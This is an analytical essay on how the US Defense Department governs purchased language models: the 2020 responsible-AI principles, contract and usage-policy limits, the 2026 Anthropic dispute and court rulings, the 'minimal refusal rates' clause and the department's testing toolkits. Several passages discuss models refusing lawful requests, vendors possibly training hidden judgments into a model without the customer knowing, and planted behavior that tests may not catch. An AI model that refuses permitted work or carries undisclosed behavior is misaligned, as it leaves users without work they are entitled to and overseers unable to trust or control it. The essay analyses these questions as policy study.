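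The critics are right about a gap in the new rules. Suppose the staff assistant consistently describes officers of one sex as "brilliant" and equally good officers of the other as "dependable". Neither word is false or partisan, so the drafts could satisfy both of the White House's principles and still lead to fewer promotions for one group. The board's promotion program is a harder case. If women had received fewer promotions in the past, a model that predicted the same for the future might be accurate about the pattern, and the harm would come from using its prediction to choose whom to promote.

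Truthfulness is a good standard for an estimate of how China will vote, but a personnel evaluation must also treat similar cases alike. The memorandum doesn't forbid vendors to train a model for this, since Hegseth barred only tuning that interferes with truthful answers. A cautious vendor might still avoid it because of how he spoke about equity. A contracting officer can't count on the October templates to get evidence of equal treatment, because Vought wants any extra requests to concern his two principles directly. If she is buying the assistant for personnel work, she would need to add her own requirement that the vendor test it on matched service records.

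## Who sets the limits on use: contracts and vendors' policies

In the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 proposal, the Defense Department decides what a system may do, and the supplier delivers a system that does it. A contracting officer who writes her own testing requirement into a purchase is acting as the board expected. A vehicle detector fits this arrangement. A company can decline to build one, much as Google chose not to renew its Project Maven contract. But once the department has the software, an analyst can run it on footage for a traffic survey or an airstrike, and it will mark the vehicles either way.

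Users instruct a language model in words and often include the purpose of the task. Its developer can therefore train it to help with a traffic survey but decline to help with an airstrike. The vendor can also set written limits in its usage policy and contract. In 2026, Anthropic lost its place as a supplier to the department because of a disagreement over two such written limits, and the dispute led to two major court rulings.

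### Usage policies, contracts and refusals

A usage policy is a vendor's rules on what customers may do with its model, and the vendor can usually revise it alone. The Intercept notes that OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and that Google dropped its own ban on weapons and surveillance work a year later. A usage policy binds the department only if a contract incorporates it.

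According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's separate policy for defense work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court described these prohibitions as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

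A contract binds both sides, and ordinarily neither can change it alone. An "any lawful use" clause lets the department use a model for any purpose the law permits, even one the vendor's usage policy prohibits. The department's own lawyers will usually be the first to judge what is lawful, and if the use is secret, a court may never review their judgment.

Models are trained to refuse certain requests. These refusals take effect at the moment of use, even if the officer typing the request has never seen the contract. The vendor can change them by training a new version or, less thoroughly, by rewriting the model's standing instructions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The CDC had not broken any rule, but Anthropic had tuned the model for the general public,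 for whom questions about dangerous diseases may look different. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to permit uses suited to the agency's work.

Refusals enforce legal limits badly because the model has only text to work from. Suppose an analyst asks the staff assistant to list everyone who attended a protest in Ohio, along with their relatives. Whether that is lawful may depend on a court order the model cannot check. If the model refuses, it may block a legitimate investigation, but if it accepts any claim of authority, an analyst without a court order can falsely claim to have one. A user can also split a prohibited project into dozens of innocent-looking requests.

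Commercial Claude also has software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. The version for national security customers has a weaker safeguard. It records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see, but it cannot block anything.

A contract's terms and a model's training can set conflicting limits. An "any lawful use" clause removes the vendor's contractual objection, but the model may still decline a request that the clause permits. To prevent that, the contracting officer also has to negotiate over how the vendor trains the model.

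### What the July 2025 agreements contain

The first agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, already gave the vendors a larger role than supplying products to a specification. The companies were to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to documents The Intercept obtained with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

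The department and the companies were to share information. The department could give the companies "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI, on which the companies would comment. Under its agreement, Google would also "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI", brief officials on how adversaries use AI, and lead seminars on deploying AI responsibly.

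This exchange could help the department follow the "reliable" principle, since a vendor that sees realistic military tasks can find out where its model fails. But it could spoil the department's tests if a vendor trained its model on the benchmarks it received, so the department would need to withhold some questions.

The contracts justify having the companies forecast their own models' risks on the grounds that the companies know what is coming next, which would help the department "avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf objects that the companies have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have favored risks that suit their interests, such as an AI arms race. Predicting a distant catastrophe can make a product sound powerful, but an officer who uses the staff assistant has more use for a forecast that the next version will handle long documents worse.

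Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the documents cast doubt on the limits that companies claim to have set. She points out that Anthropic and OpenAI spoke of "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". This may not be inconsistent, because "autonomous systems" can include unarmed supply boats as well as weapons. But she is right more broadly that these companies were advising the department on its AI strategy while the public argument concerned only two prohibited uses.

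### From the memorandum to the ban

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December 4, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Michael, the under secretary, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

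On January 9, 2026, Secretary Hegseth turned the Department of War's negotiating position into policy in a strategy memorandum. He demanded models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Another disagreement concerned the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes extensively from a later appeals court opinion, recounts press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns to the contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Michael wrote that such questioning raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The U.S. District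 Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that, before the department took any action against Anthropic, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the use.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and, according to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

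Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Defense Department had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then banned military contractors from doing any business with the company.

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks that same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI says the agreement rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the department accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it was punishing Anthropic for. One explanation is that OpenAI's limits mostly restate existing law, whereas Anthropic's went beyond it. That would fit the view in The Intercept's *The Pentagon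 Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the agreement's wording ultimately permits any use the government considers legal. Officials have blacked out too much of the text for outsiders to check what it permits.

The department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. The label lets the department exclude a supplier whose products could let someone sabotage or disrupt its systems. Anthropic received the notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that week, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

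In May the department announced agreements with other companies for work on classified networks. Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a move from pilot projects to everyday use.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had designated it under two laws. It challenged one designation in the district court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

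In an early ruling on March 26, the California court suspended the measures before it. On April 8, however, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges were reluctant to take on "judicial management of how, and through whom," the department obtained AI during a war.

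On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The statute at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and the court found that Anthropic did not meet this definition. The court also stressed that the department remained free to choose its vendors. The ruling therefore protects a company that criticizes the department's terms but does not require the department to accept the company's terms.

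Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic said in that case, in technical declarations which the government did not rebut, that it only supplies the model and cannot access, change or shut it down once it runs on the department's systems. A vendor has far less control under this arrangement than when it hosts the model on its own servers.

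According to the same declarations, the department and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real uses and compare the results with earlier baselines and with human answers. The declarations are better evidence of testing than the department offered when reporters asked about the 2025 awards, but they cover only one vendor's models, and an officer could not learn from them how often those models fail.

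The government then fell back on another worry, that Anthropic could build its "moral and policy judgments" into a future model without telling the department. It said this risk existed whatever rights the contract gave the department, and so conceded that the "any lawful use" clause it demanded cannot reveal a hidden change in a model's training. The government also accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and was left relying on distrust of the company.

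The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one on September 25. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this definition requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic because it rejected an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

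Anthropic presented evidence that it had no remote off switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, saying that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

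The two courts largely considered different stages of a model's use. A vendor that has handed over a fixed copy cannot interfere with an upcoming operation. But its training decisions affect the department with every new version, and the 30-day rule makes new versions more frequent. The department can reduce this dependence by testing each version for new refusals before it replaces the old one, or by keeping the old one longer. Both require more than a change to the contract's wording.

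The majority's reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic, since every vendor shapes what its model does and declines to do. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deliberate subversion, which would not include openly refusing to sell for certain uses. Her reading is closer than the majority's to the ordinary idea of a supply-chain attack. The majority could reply that a commander whose software won't carry out an order loses the same function whether someone sabotaged the software or the vendor restricted it on principle.

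The rulings can coexist because the statutes differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower statute. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). As of early December, no decision on the request appears to be public, so the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

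### "Minimal refusal rates"

A clause in a released update to OpenAI's 2025 contract, labeled P00003, would have required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI and the department both deny that this language is in force. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the department proposed it in an early draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the company has "never agreed" to such a requirement. A department spokesman said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

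There is some doubt about whether the document was final. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not final. On February 6, OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document agreeing to an expanded P00003, but neither has released the text they say they signed. The February 27 agreement has a section with the same heading, but officials blacked out everything under it.

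According to OpenAI, the department asked for a model that would rarely refuse requests. No one has shown that OpenAI ever accepted this as an obligation, and the denials are specific enough that it would be wrong to call it a current contract term.

Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That reading may go too far, since a model that seldom refuses could still run alongside monitoring software or restrictions on what an agent can do. But the phrase is seriously flawed as a specification because it does not distinguish mistaken refusals from justified ones.

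Suppose a unit sends 10,000 requests, ten of which are plainly unlawful. One model refuses nine of the unlawful requests and, by mistake, ten lawful ones, for a refusal rate of 0.19 percent. Another refuses nothing. A buyer who wants the lowest refusal rate will choose the second model, even though it helped with all ten unlawful requests. A better specification would set a low target refusal rate for lawful military requests and a high one for requests whose wording shows they are unlawful.

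The first target seems achievable for some work. The GPT and Gemini models refused nothing in the tests by Johns and colleagues. However, those questions were about rules, and a request to rank targets for a strike could produce many more refusals. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it for help with such a ranking.

### The case against a vendor's veto

Voters can remove a president, Congress can forbid a military practice or refuse to fund it, and courts can stop one that breaks the law. None of them chose the executives of an AI company. Civilian control of the armed forces would mean little if a company's board could overrule the government's civilian leaders. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

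The argument holds even if Anthropic's limits are good. A different company could use the same power to keep its model out of operations against a country where it hoped to do business. If each vendor had its own list of forbidden uses, the military might be able to carry out a lawful order with Gemini but not with Claude, and the lists could change when a company changed owners. Michael also described a practical danger. In a sworn declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing an incoming missile cannot wait for a vendor's approval.

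The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic sought an operational role beyond its usage policy. The phone call would have been a clumsy way to relax a limit.

The department is right that a company should not decide which operations the country conducts, but that doesn't mean every company must sell its product for every lawful purpose. A company that declines to sell has little power to block an operation when the buyer has alternatives, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors. The argument for overriding a vendor would be much stronger if a single company had the only adequate model and the country urgently needed it.

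The department also says it doesn't want the prohibited uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it has "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement". If so, Anthropic's prohibitions would have restricted the department little in practice. But the department could equally ask why a vendor insists on prohibiting what is already illegal.

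An "any lawful use" clause excludes only uses that the law prohibits, and the Department of Defense's own prohibitions may not match the law. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, and it is department policy, which a secretary can revise without Congress. A vendor that accepts the clause therefore also accepts lawful uses that the department forbids today but may allow next year.

### What a vendor knows

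Amodei defended the prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare mainly on grounds of reliability. He wrote to Michael on January 15 that Anthropic based its proposals on its understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and was not trying to second-guess military expertise. In his public statement, he said that some uses are beyond what current technology "can safely and reliably do".

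An AI vendor that warns against uses its model can't handle reliably is like a crane maker that marks a ten-ton limit on the arm. The buyer owns the crane and decides what to build, but the maker has the load tests. The AI vendor knows even more relative to its buyer because, as the traceability problems show, the department often cannot see how a model was made. A commander's legal authority to override the vendor's warning does not make the model more reliable.

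A crane's maker can publish its load tests and set a higher limit for a stronger crane. Similarly, a vendor that prohibits a use because its model is unreliable should specify which failures worry it and what test result would satisfy it. Otherwise nobody can tell when the reason no longer applies. Anthropic knows much less about the battlefield than the department does, and by its own account it cannot see how the department uses the model.

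Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is only partly about reliability. Amodei worried that a model might collect more about Americans than the user intended. But Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address", a concern that applies even if a model performs surveillance very well. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to combine someone's public posts, purchases and movements into a profile. Profiling a million people would take about 500 analysts a full year, so few agencies would try it even if they could lawfully obtain each piece of information. A model could remove that practical limit without any change in the law.

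This is a good reason for Congress to revisit the law, but a weaker one for a company to fill the gap, because the company has no public mandate and Congress might draw the line elsewhere. Still, legislation can take years, and a vendor has to decide now what it will sell. Anthropic offered several times to help the department move to another supplier, which suggests it was following its own conscience as a seller more than trying to govern.

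### Limits the public cannot check

Critics of both sides argue that negotiation between a department and a company is no substitute for public oversight. The 2025 agreements became public only through a lawsuit, and many pages are still blacked out. If OpenAI says its contract prohibits mass surveillance and a critic says it permits anything lawful, neither can settle the dispute publicly. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology told The Intercept that the public deserves to know "how and under what constraints" the department uses these models.

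Company policies are no firmer, as OpenAI and Google showed when they abandoned their bans. Khlaaf is troubled that companies make decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations". She objects to companies choosing targeting safeguards for much the same reason that Hegseth objects to a company having a veto, but she does not trust the department's use of the models either, so she draws a different conclusion.

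In Congress, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) accepts that adopting commercial products quickly is a legitimate aim but criticizes the January memorandum for its "clear disregard for mechanisms to ensure proper legal oversight".

Some of the blacked-out text that critics complain about may deserve protection, because publishing every safeguard on a military model would help enemies look for ways around it. But an enemy would learn very little from a clause on whether the department may use a model to profile Americans en masse. The department could publish that kind of term and give the technical details to the congressional committees that already handle classified programs.

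### Lawful use and the 2020 principles

The board wrote its principles to add to existing law, so they matter only where a lawful use might still be wrong or careless. Suppose an office wants the staff assistant to rank possible targets but has never tested it for that. The law of war may permit a commander to consult the ranking, and the "any lawful use" clause prevents the vendor from objecting. The reliability principle still requires the office to define the use and test the model for it first.

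The clause is therefore compatible with the principles, because it governs what the vendor may forbid, while the principles cover what the department should require of itself. But removing the vendor's limits means that restraint depends more on the principles, which are department policy that officials can waive or rewrite. The department could not change a negotiated contract term without the vendor's consent.

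The principles can settle part of the dispute over lethal autonomous warfare without settling who has the better claim to decide. If Anthropic believes a model is too unreliable to choose targets, it can give its evidence to the department's testers to check. If the model fails, the "reliable" principle gives an official a reason to withhold approval, even though the law and the contract would both allow the use. The vendor would inform the decision but could not veto it. This works only if the department treats the principle as binding and the vendor discloses failures even when doing so may cost it sales.

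The principles do much less to limit mass surveillance. They regulate how the department builds, tests and supervises AI, but barely cover which purposes are acceptable. A program that profiled every American could satisfy all five principles and still be something a free country should not do. To satisfy them, it would need a well-defined use, thorough tests, auditable records, similar error rates for every group, named officials in charge and a working off switch.

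## Attempts to adapt the framework to language models

Between 2021 and 2024, Defense Department officials tried to turn the five principles into procedures for defining a system's intended use, testing the system for that use and keeping records. The last procedures they wrote in this period were for generative AI, which includes language models.

### From memorandum to toolkit

In May 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum and set six priorities for carrying them out: governance, troops' trust in AI, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. In 2022 she signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divided the priorities into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office.

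*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes the resulting arrangement. The department's AI office, CDAO, writes the guidance, and the military services and defense agencies carry it out with staff and money they find on their own. Officials told the auditors that appointing a lead for responsible AI in each of these organizations was among the first tasks completed.

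The Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023 guides a team through a product's whole life, because Hicks did not want the Pathway to become "a final check-in-the-box before fielding" (quoted by Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). Its core is SHIELD, an assessment named after the initials of its six steps (CDAO, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*). A team records its worries as "statements of concern", makes them measurable, and returns to them as the product changes.

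CDAO called this process "voluntary" when it released the toolkit. A team that skips a question therefore breaks no rule, although the principles behind the question still apply to the team.

### The generative AI toolkit

Hicks set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to study generative AI for the department. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (December 2024) lists invented facts, unexplained outputs, security weaknesses and immature testing methods among the technology's limits. The task force wanted leaders to use generative AI only where it was "well suited" and to put testers inside pilot projects.

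The task force also recommended its own closure and divided its remaining work among permanent offices. That work included experiments to deepen the department's understanding of generative AI "before enterprise-wide deployment". GenAI.mil opened to the whole workforce a year later. Some pilots had taken place by then, and the models had improved, but the department has not published results that an officer could use to judge which tasks the models suit.

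On December 11, 2024, the office released a version of the toolkit for generative AI. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), it carries out an earlier memorandum on governing the technology, adds 33 tools for its particular risks, and keeps the structure of the 2023 toolkit. A team that wants software to summarize truck maintenance reports would go through it roughly as follows:

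1. Prescreen the idea. The team asks whether it needs generative AI at all. If mechanics only want a list of overdue oil changes, an ordinary database search is cheaper and more dependable.
2. Set foundations. The team writes down the intended use, the laws and policies that apply, and its statements of concern. One might be that a summary could omit a warning not to drive a truck.
3. Hone operationalizations. The team turns each concern into a measure, such as the share of "do not drive" warnings missing from the summaries, and sets a limit.
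4. Improve and innovate. The team looks for ways to reduce the risk. It might require the software to copy every safety warning word for word.
5. Evaluate status. The team measures the product against its limits and decides whether it is ready.
6. Log for traceability. The team records the decisions, results and people responsible.
7. Detect problems through continuous monitoring. The team watches for worse performance in service and returns to the earlier steps when something changes.

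The six SHIELD steps are numbered starting at two. A team repeats the relevant steps as it moves from an idea to development or purchase, testing, deployment and use.

In keynote slides about the toolkit, Johnson (2025) describes an interactive version that filters the questions by a person's job and a "rapid deployment" version with only the most essential ones. Johnson also says that the AI assurance workforce has gaps and that methods for testing alignment are immature.

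The toolkit closes two gaps well for the maintenance project. It requires the team to state a bounded task, which gives testers something to work from, and to record who is responsible for the product. Setting limits in advance also makes a later shutdown easier to justify. But the toolkit cannot give the team the vendor's training records or stop the vendor from changing the model.

It is also designed for projects. An officer who opens a chat window to compare two sergeants has no project leader, prescreening or statement of concern. The staff who run GenAI.mil could complete one assessment for the whole site, but in step two they would have to enter "any written task" as the intended use.

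The next team may learn little from even a good assessment. A separate GAO review found that the department was not prepared to collect lessons from its AI purchases, such as useful contract terms on testing, because its policies did not require it. The toolkit's final stage calls for this kind of learning.

### Are the principles still in force?

No official source settles this directly. Nobody in the department appears to have published an order repealing the 2020 principles, the 2021 memorandum or the Pathway, and several official sources treat them as current:

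- In December 2025, the department's website stated that it did "not develop or deploy AI capabilities unless they are aligned" with the principles, as CDAO's *Responsible AI* records.
- In February 2026, a month after Hegseth's strategy memorandum, CDAO described its toolkit as a way of carrying out "the DoW AI Ethical Principles". Somebody had changed the department's name on the page and kept the principles.
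- In June 2026, CDAO's *Resources* page listed both toolkits.
- In October 2026, GAO used the present tense for the principles and for the duties that the Pathway assigns. The auditors treated Hegseth's memorandum as the latest in a series of documents on responsible AI, not as the end of the series.

The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also contains the five principles, so the principles have a firmer basis when applied to those weapons than to an office chatbot.

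The best evidence that the five principles no longer all apply is Hegseth's January speech, in which he redefined responsible AI and dismissed "equitable AI". MilitarySpot reprints the passage, including the words "effective immediately". A secretary can change department policy, and his strategy memorandum ordered officials to bring all AI guidance into line with the memorandum. But a speech is a poor way to repeal a signed policy, and the memorandum does not name the five principles. In December 2026, the equitable principle was still in a signed policy, even though the secretary had rejected it publicly.

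The principles probably remain in force on paper, though the equitable one is in serious doubt. The Pathway also seems to be current, and the toolkits are available to anyone. It is less clear how much they affect daily work. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), an NPR article, reports that officials admitted to GAO auditors that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. GAO found weaknesses in collaboration and staffing, and recommended that the office define who does what in its responsible AI forum and how often the forum meets. The framework's main forum lacks a fixed meeting schedule, so the framework is hardly a strong check on a rollout to three million people.

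In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term does not alter existing regulations. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said its programs would continue uninterrupted.

However, by late November the office's redesigned website named only Stanley and his deputy. Spokespeople would not confirm who directed the Maven Smart System. The "responsible" principle can bind an official who is not publicly named, but industry partners and troops need to know whom to call when something goes wrong.

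### What Congress requires

Congress has given the department some duties that a secretary cannot waive. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires a team from across the department to oversee the assessment of AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the team must write a department-wide framework for AI that the department develops or buys.

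Courtney gives June 2026 as the deadline for creating the team and June 2027 for the framework, so the framework could be finished 18 months after GenAI.mil opened. According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the department must assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team ends by 2030 (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025)).

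The act requires the framework to cover performance standards, testing procedures, security and "compliance with ethical principles", as quoted by Lawfare. The quoted phrase does not specify whose principles or how many, so the team could adopt the five principles from 2020, revise them or write others. How much an assessment reveals also depends on what counts as a major system. If the team treats GenAI.mil as one system, it can assess the site's security and average performance and still learn little about supply plans.

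A separate provision requires a security policy for AI within 180 days, a deadline that passed on June 16, 2026, and a report by August 31 (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025)). It covers threats such as malicious instructions planted in a model's input, tampering with the model, and data leaks. The act also creates a committee on the future of AI, which must report to Congress by January 31, 2027 (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025)). In 2019, the Defense Innovation Board had asked for a senior steering committee.

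A House Armed Services subcommittee draft for fiscal year 2027 includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The reporting program would help the department notice failures that no single office sees often enough to recognize. The deployment framework could help testers or rush them, depending on what it requires before deployment. It is unclear whether either provision will be in the final act.

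### Assess the use, not the model

The strongest case for keeping the principles is that they have always applied to uses of models rather than to the models themselves. An engineer who uses a spreadsheet to work out a bridge's maximum load has to check that spreadsheet, even though nobody certifies the spreadsheet program for every calculation. On this view, the department should ask whether ChatGPT is reliable enough for a particular job, because "Is ChatGPT reliable?" is a badly formed question.

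The department's procedures already support this approach. The department counts AI by "use case", a specific scenario in which staff use it, and had reported 378 use cases by February 2026, according to GAO. Its testers are also adopting the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of conditions. An assurance case can cover a use of a general model as easily as a vehicle detector.

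By this argument, the vendor's secrecy is also less damaging. A tester who has measured a model's errors on 500 maintenance reports has useful evidence about how it will handle the next one, even if she doesn't know what it was trained on. She still cannot rule out planted behavior that her tests did not trigger.

The comparison with a spreadsheet is limited because a spreadsheet calculates what its user wrote, and anyone with the formulas can check them. A language model adds facts and judgments that the user didn't supply, and the user may not know where each part of the output came from. This makes it more important to test how the model is used, but also harder.

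The staff assistant could take two forms, both running on the same purchased model. The first accepts only files from the maintenance database. It returns a summary in a fixed layout, with each line linked to its source, and the department keeps the same model version until a new one passes the tests. The second is an open chat window where an officer can type anything. The table assumes that the department seriously tries to follow each principle.

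| Principle | Maintenance-report summarizer | Open chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Met. A named officer approves the tool, and mechanics can check each line. | Met in part. The user is answerable, but nobody has approved the task, and later readers may not know a model wrote the text. |
| Equitable | Met. Testers can compare errors across units, vehicle types and report writers. | Met in part. Testers can check foreseeable tasks, such as personnel evaluations, but not the rest. |
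| Traceable | Met in part. Staff can trace each line to a report, but not how the vendor trained the model. | Met in part. Logs can hold the request and output, but often not the purpose, and the training is just as obscure. |
| Reliable | Met. The use fits in one sentence, and old reports supply test cases. | Fails. There is no well-defined use to test within. |
| Governable | Met. A program can check for missing warnings, and mechanics can go back to reading the reports. | Met in part. Administrators can close the site, but they have no standard for recognizing most bad answers. |

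The summarizer can be tested even under the 30-day rule. If a mechanic takes five minutes to judge each summary, checking the 299 trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 percent takes about 25 hours. One person could repeat the test in a week whenever the vendor released a new version.

The defender is therefore right about the summarizer. The chat window has only one outright failure in the table, but most of its other weaknesses also arise because its intended function is undefined. Until someone defines that function, nobody can assign the right approver, choose the relevant comparison groups or recognize a departure from it.

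Replacing the chat window with narrow tools would also remove much of what the department paid for, and people would work around the tools. If the summarizer cannot show which trucks can leave tomorrow, a planner who wants to know will paste the maintenance reports into a chat window.

The number of tools to assess is also a problem. The office's agent builder, which lets staff chain models into workflows without writing code, has produced 100,000 agent tools, according to AFCEA, an association for defense communications. Spending two working days assessing each one would take 1.6 million hours, or a year's work for about 800 people. Many are probably near-duplicates or abandoned experiments. The department could therefore assess common templates once and look closely only at the tools that affect safety, careers or operations, but it would first have to sort all 100,000 to find them.

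A more practical version of the argument limits what the open window can be used for. The department could allow it for drafts that users can check unaided and where an error would do little harm, and forbid it for targeting, personnel decisions and vehicle safety unless an assessed tool exists. That is a real use policy, though it makes users responsible for noticing when a request would break the rule. The department could test compliance by reading a random sample of logs. If 30 of 1,000 sampled requests broke the rule, the true share would probably be between 2 and 4 percent, or two to four million requests a week if the weekly total were 100 million.

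### NATO and Britain

NATO's six principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, closely resemble the five American principles but add lawfulness as a separate principle. Like its American counterpart, NATO's reliability principle calls for explicit, well-defined use cases and for testing within them. NATO officials would therefore have the same difficulty as American officials in applying it to an open-ended chat interface.

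Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 defence directive on dependable AI, turns five British principles into duties for people who develop, buy and use AI. The principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The directive is more binding than a voluntary toolkit, and it makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organizations. Neither the NATO nor the British list has a separate principle for purchased general models. It is less clear how far British teams adapt the detailed duties to such models.

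### Making the model replaceable

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) starts from the dispute with Anthropic. It defines decision sovereignty as a state's control over which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets which task, when versions change, what the system refuses, what the records contain, and who approves the final action. A vendor can weaken this control unintentionally, such as by updating a model or by becoming so convenient that staff adopt its limits as their own.

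The proposed remedy is to surround the vendor's model with state-owned software. This software labels incoming data with its source, sends the task to one of several models and converts the answer into a common format. It then applies the state's own rules, passes serious matters to a human reviewer and records everything. No model can trigger an operation by itself. If one vendor withdraws, the software sends the work to another model or to a simpler fallback.

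This would supply two of the board's missing conditions: an owner able to stop the system, and a department that sets the limits on its use. Labels showing the source and date of each claim might also have alerted the planner to the mistake about the clinic. Any contracting officer could usefully ask, as Wei and Shu do, whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

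The design gives less control over refusals than Wei and Shu suggest. State-owned software can block a request that the model would have answered, but it cannot make a model answer a request that its training leads it to refuse. The software can only send the request to another model, which may have had similar training. Replaceability also has greater drawbacks than the diagram implies. Three interchangeable models need three sets of tests, and a common format may discard abilities that only one of them has. Wei and Shu do not quantify these drawbacks.

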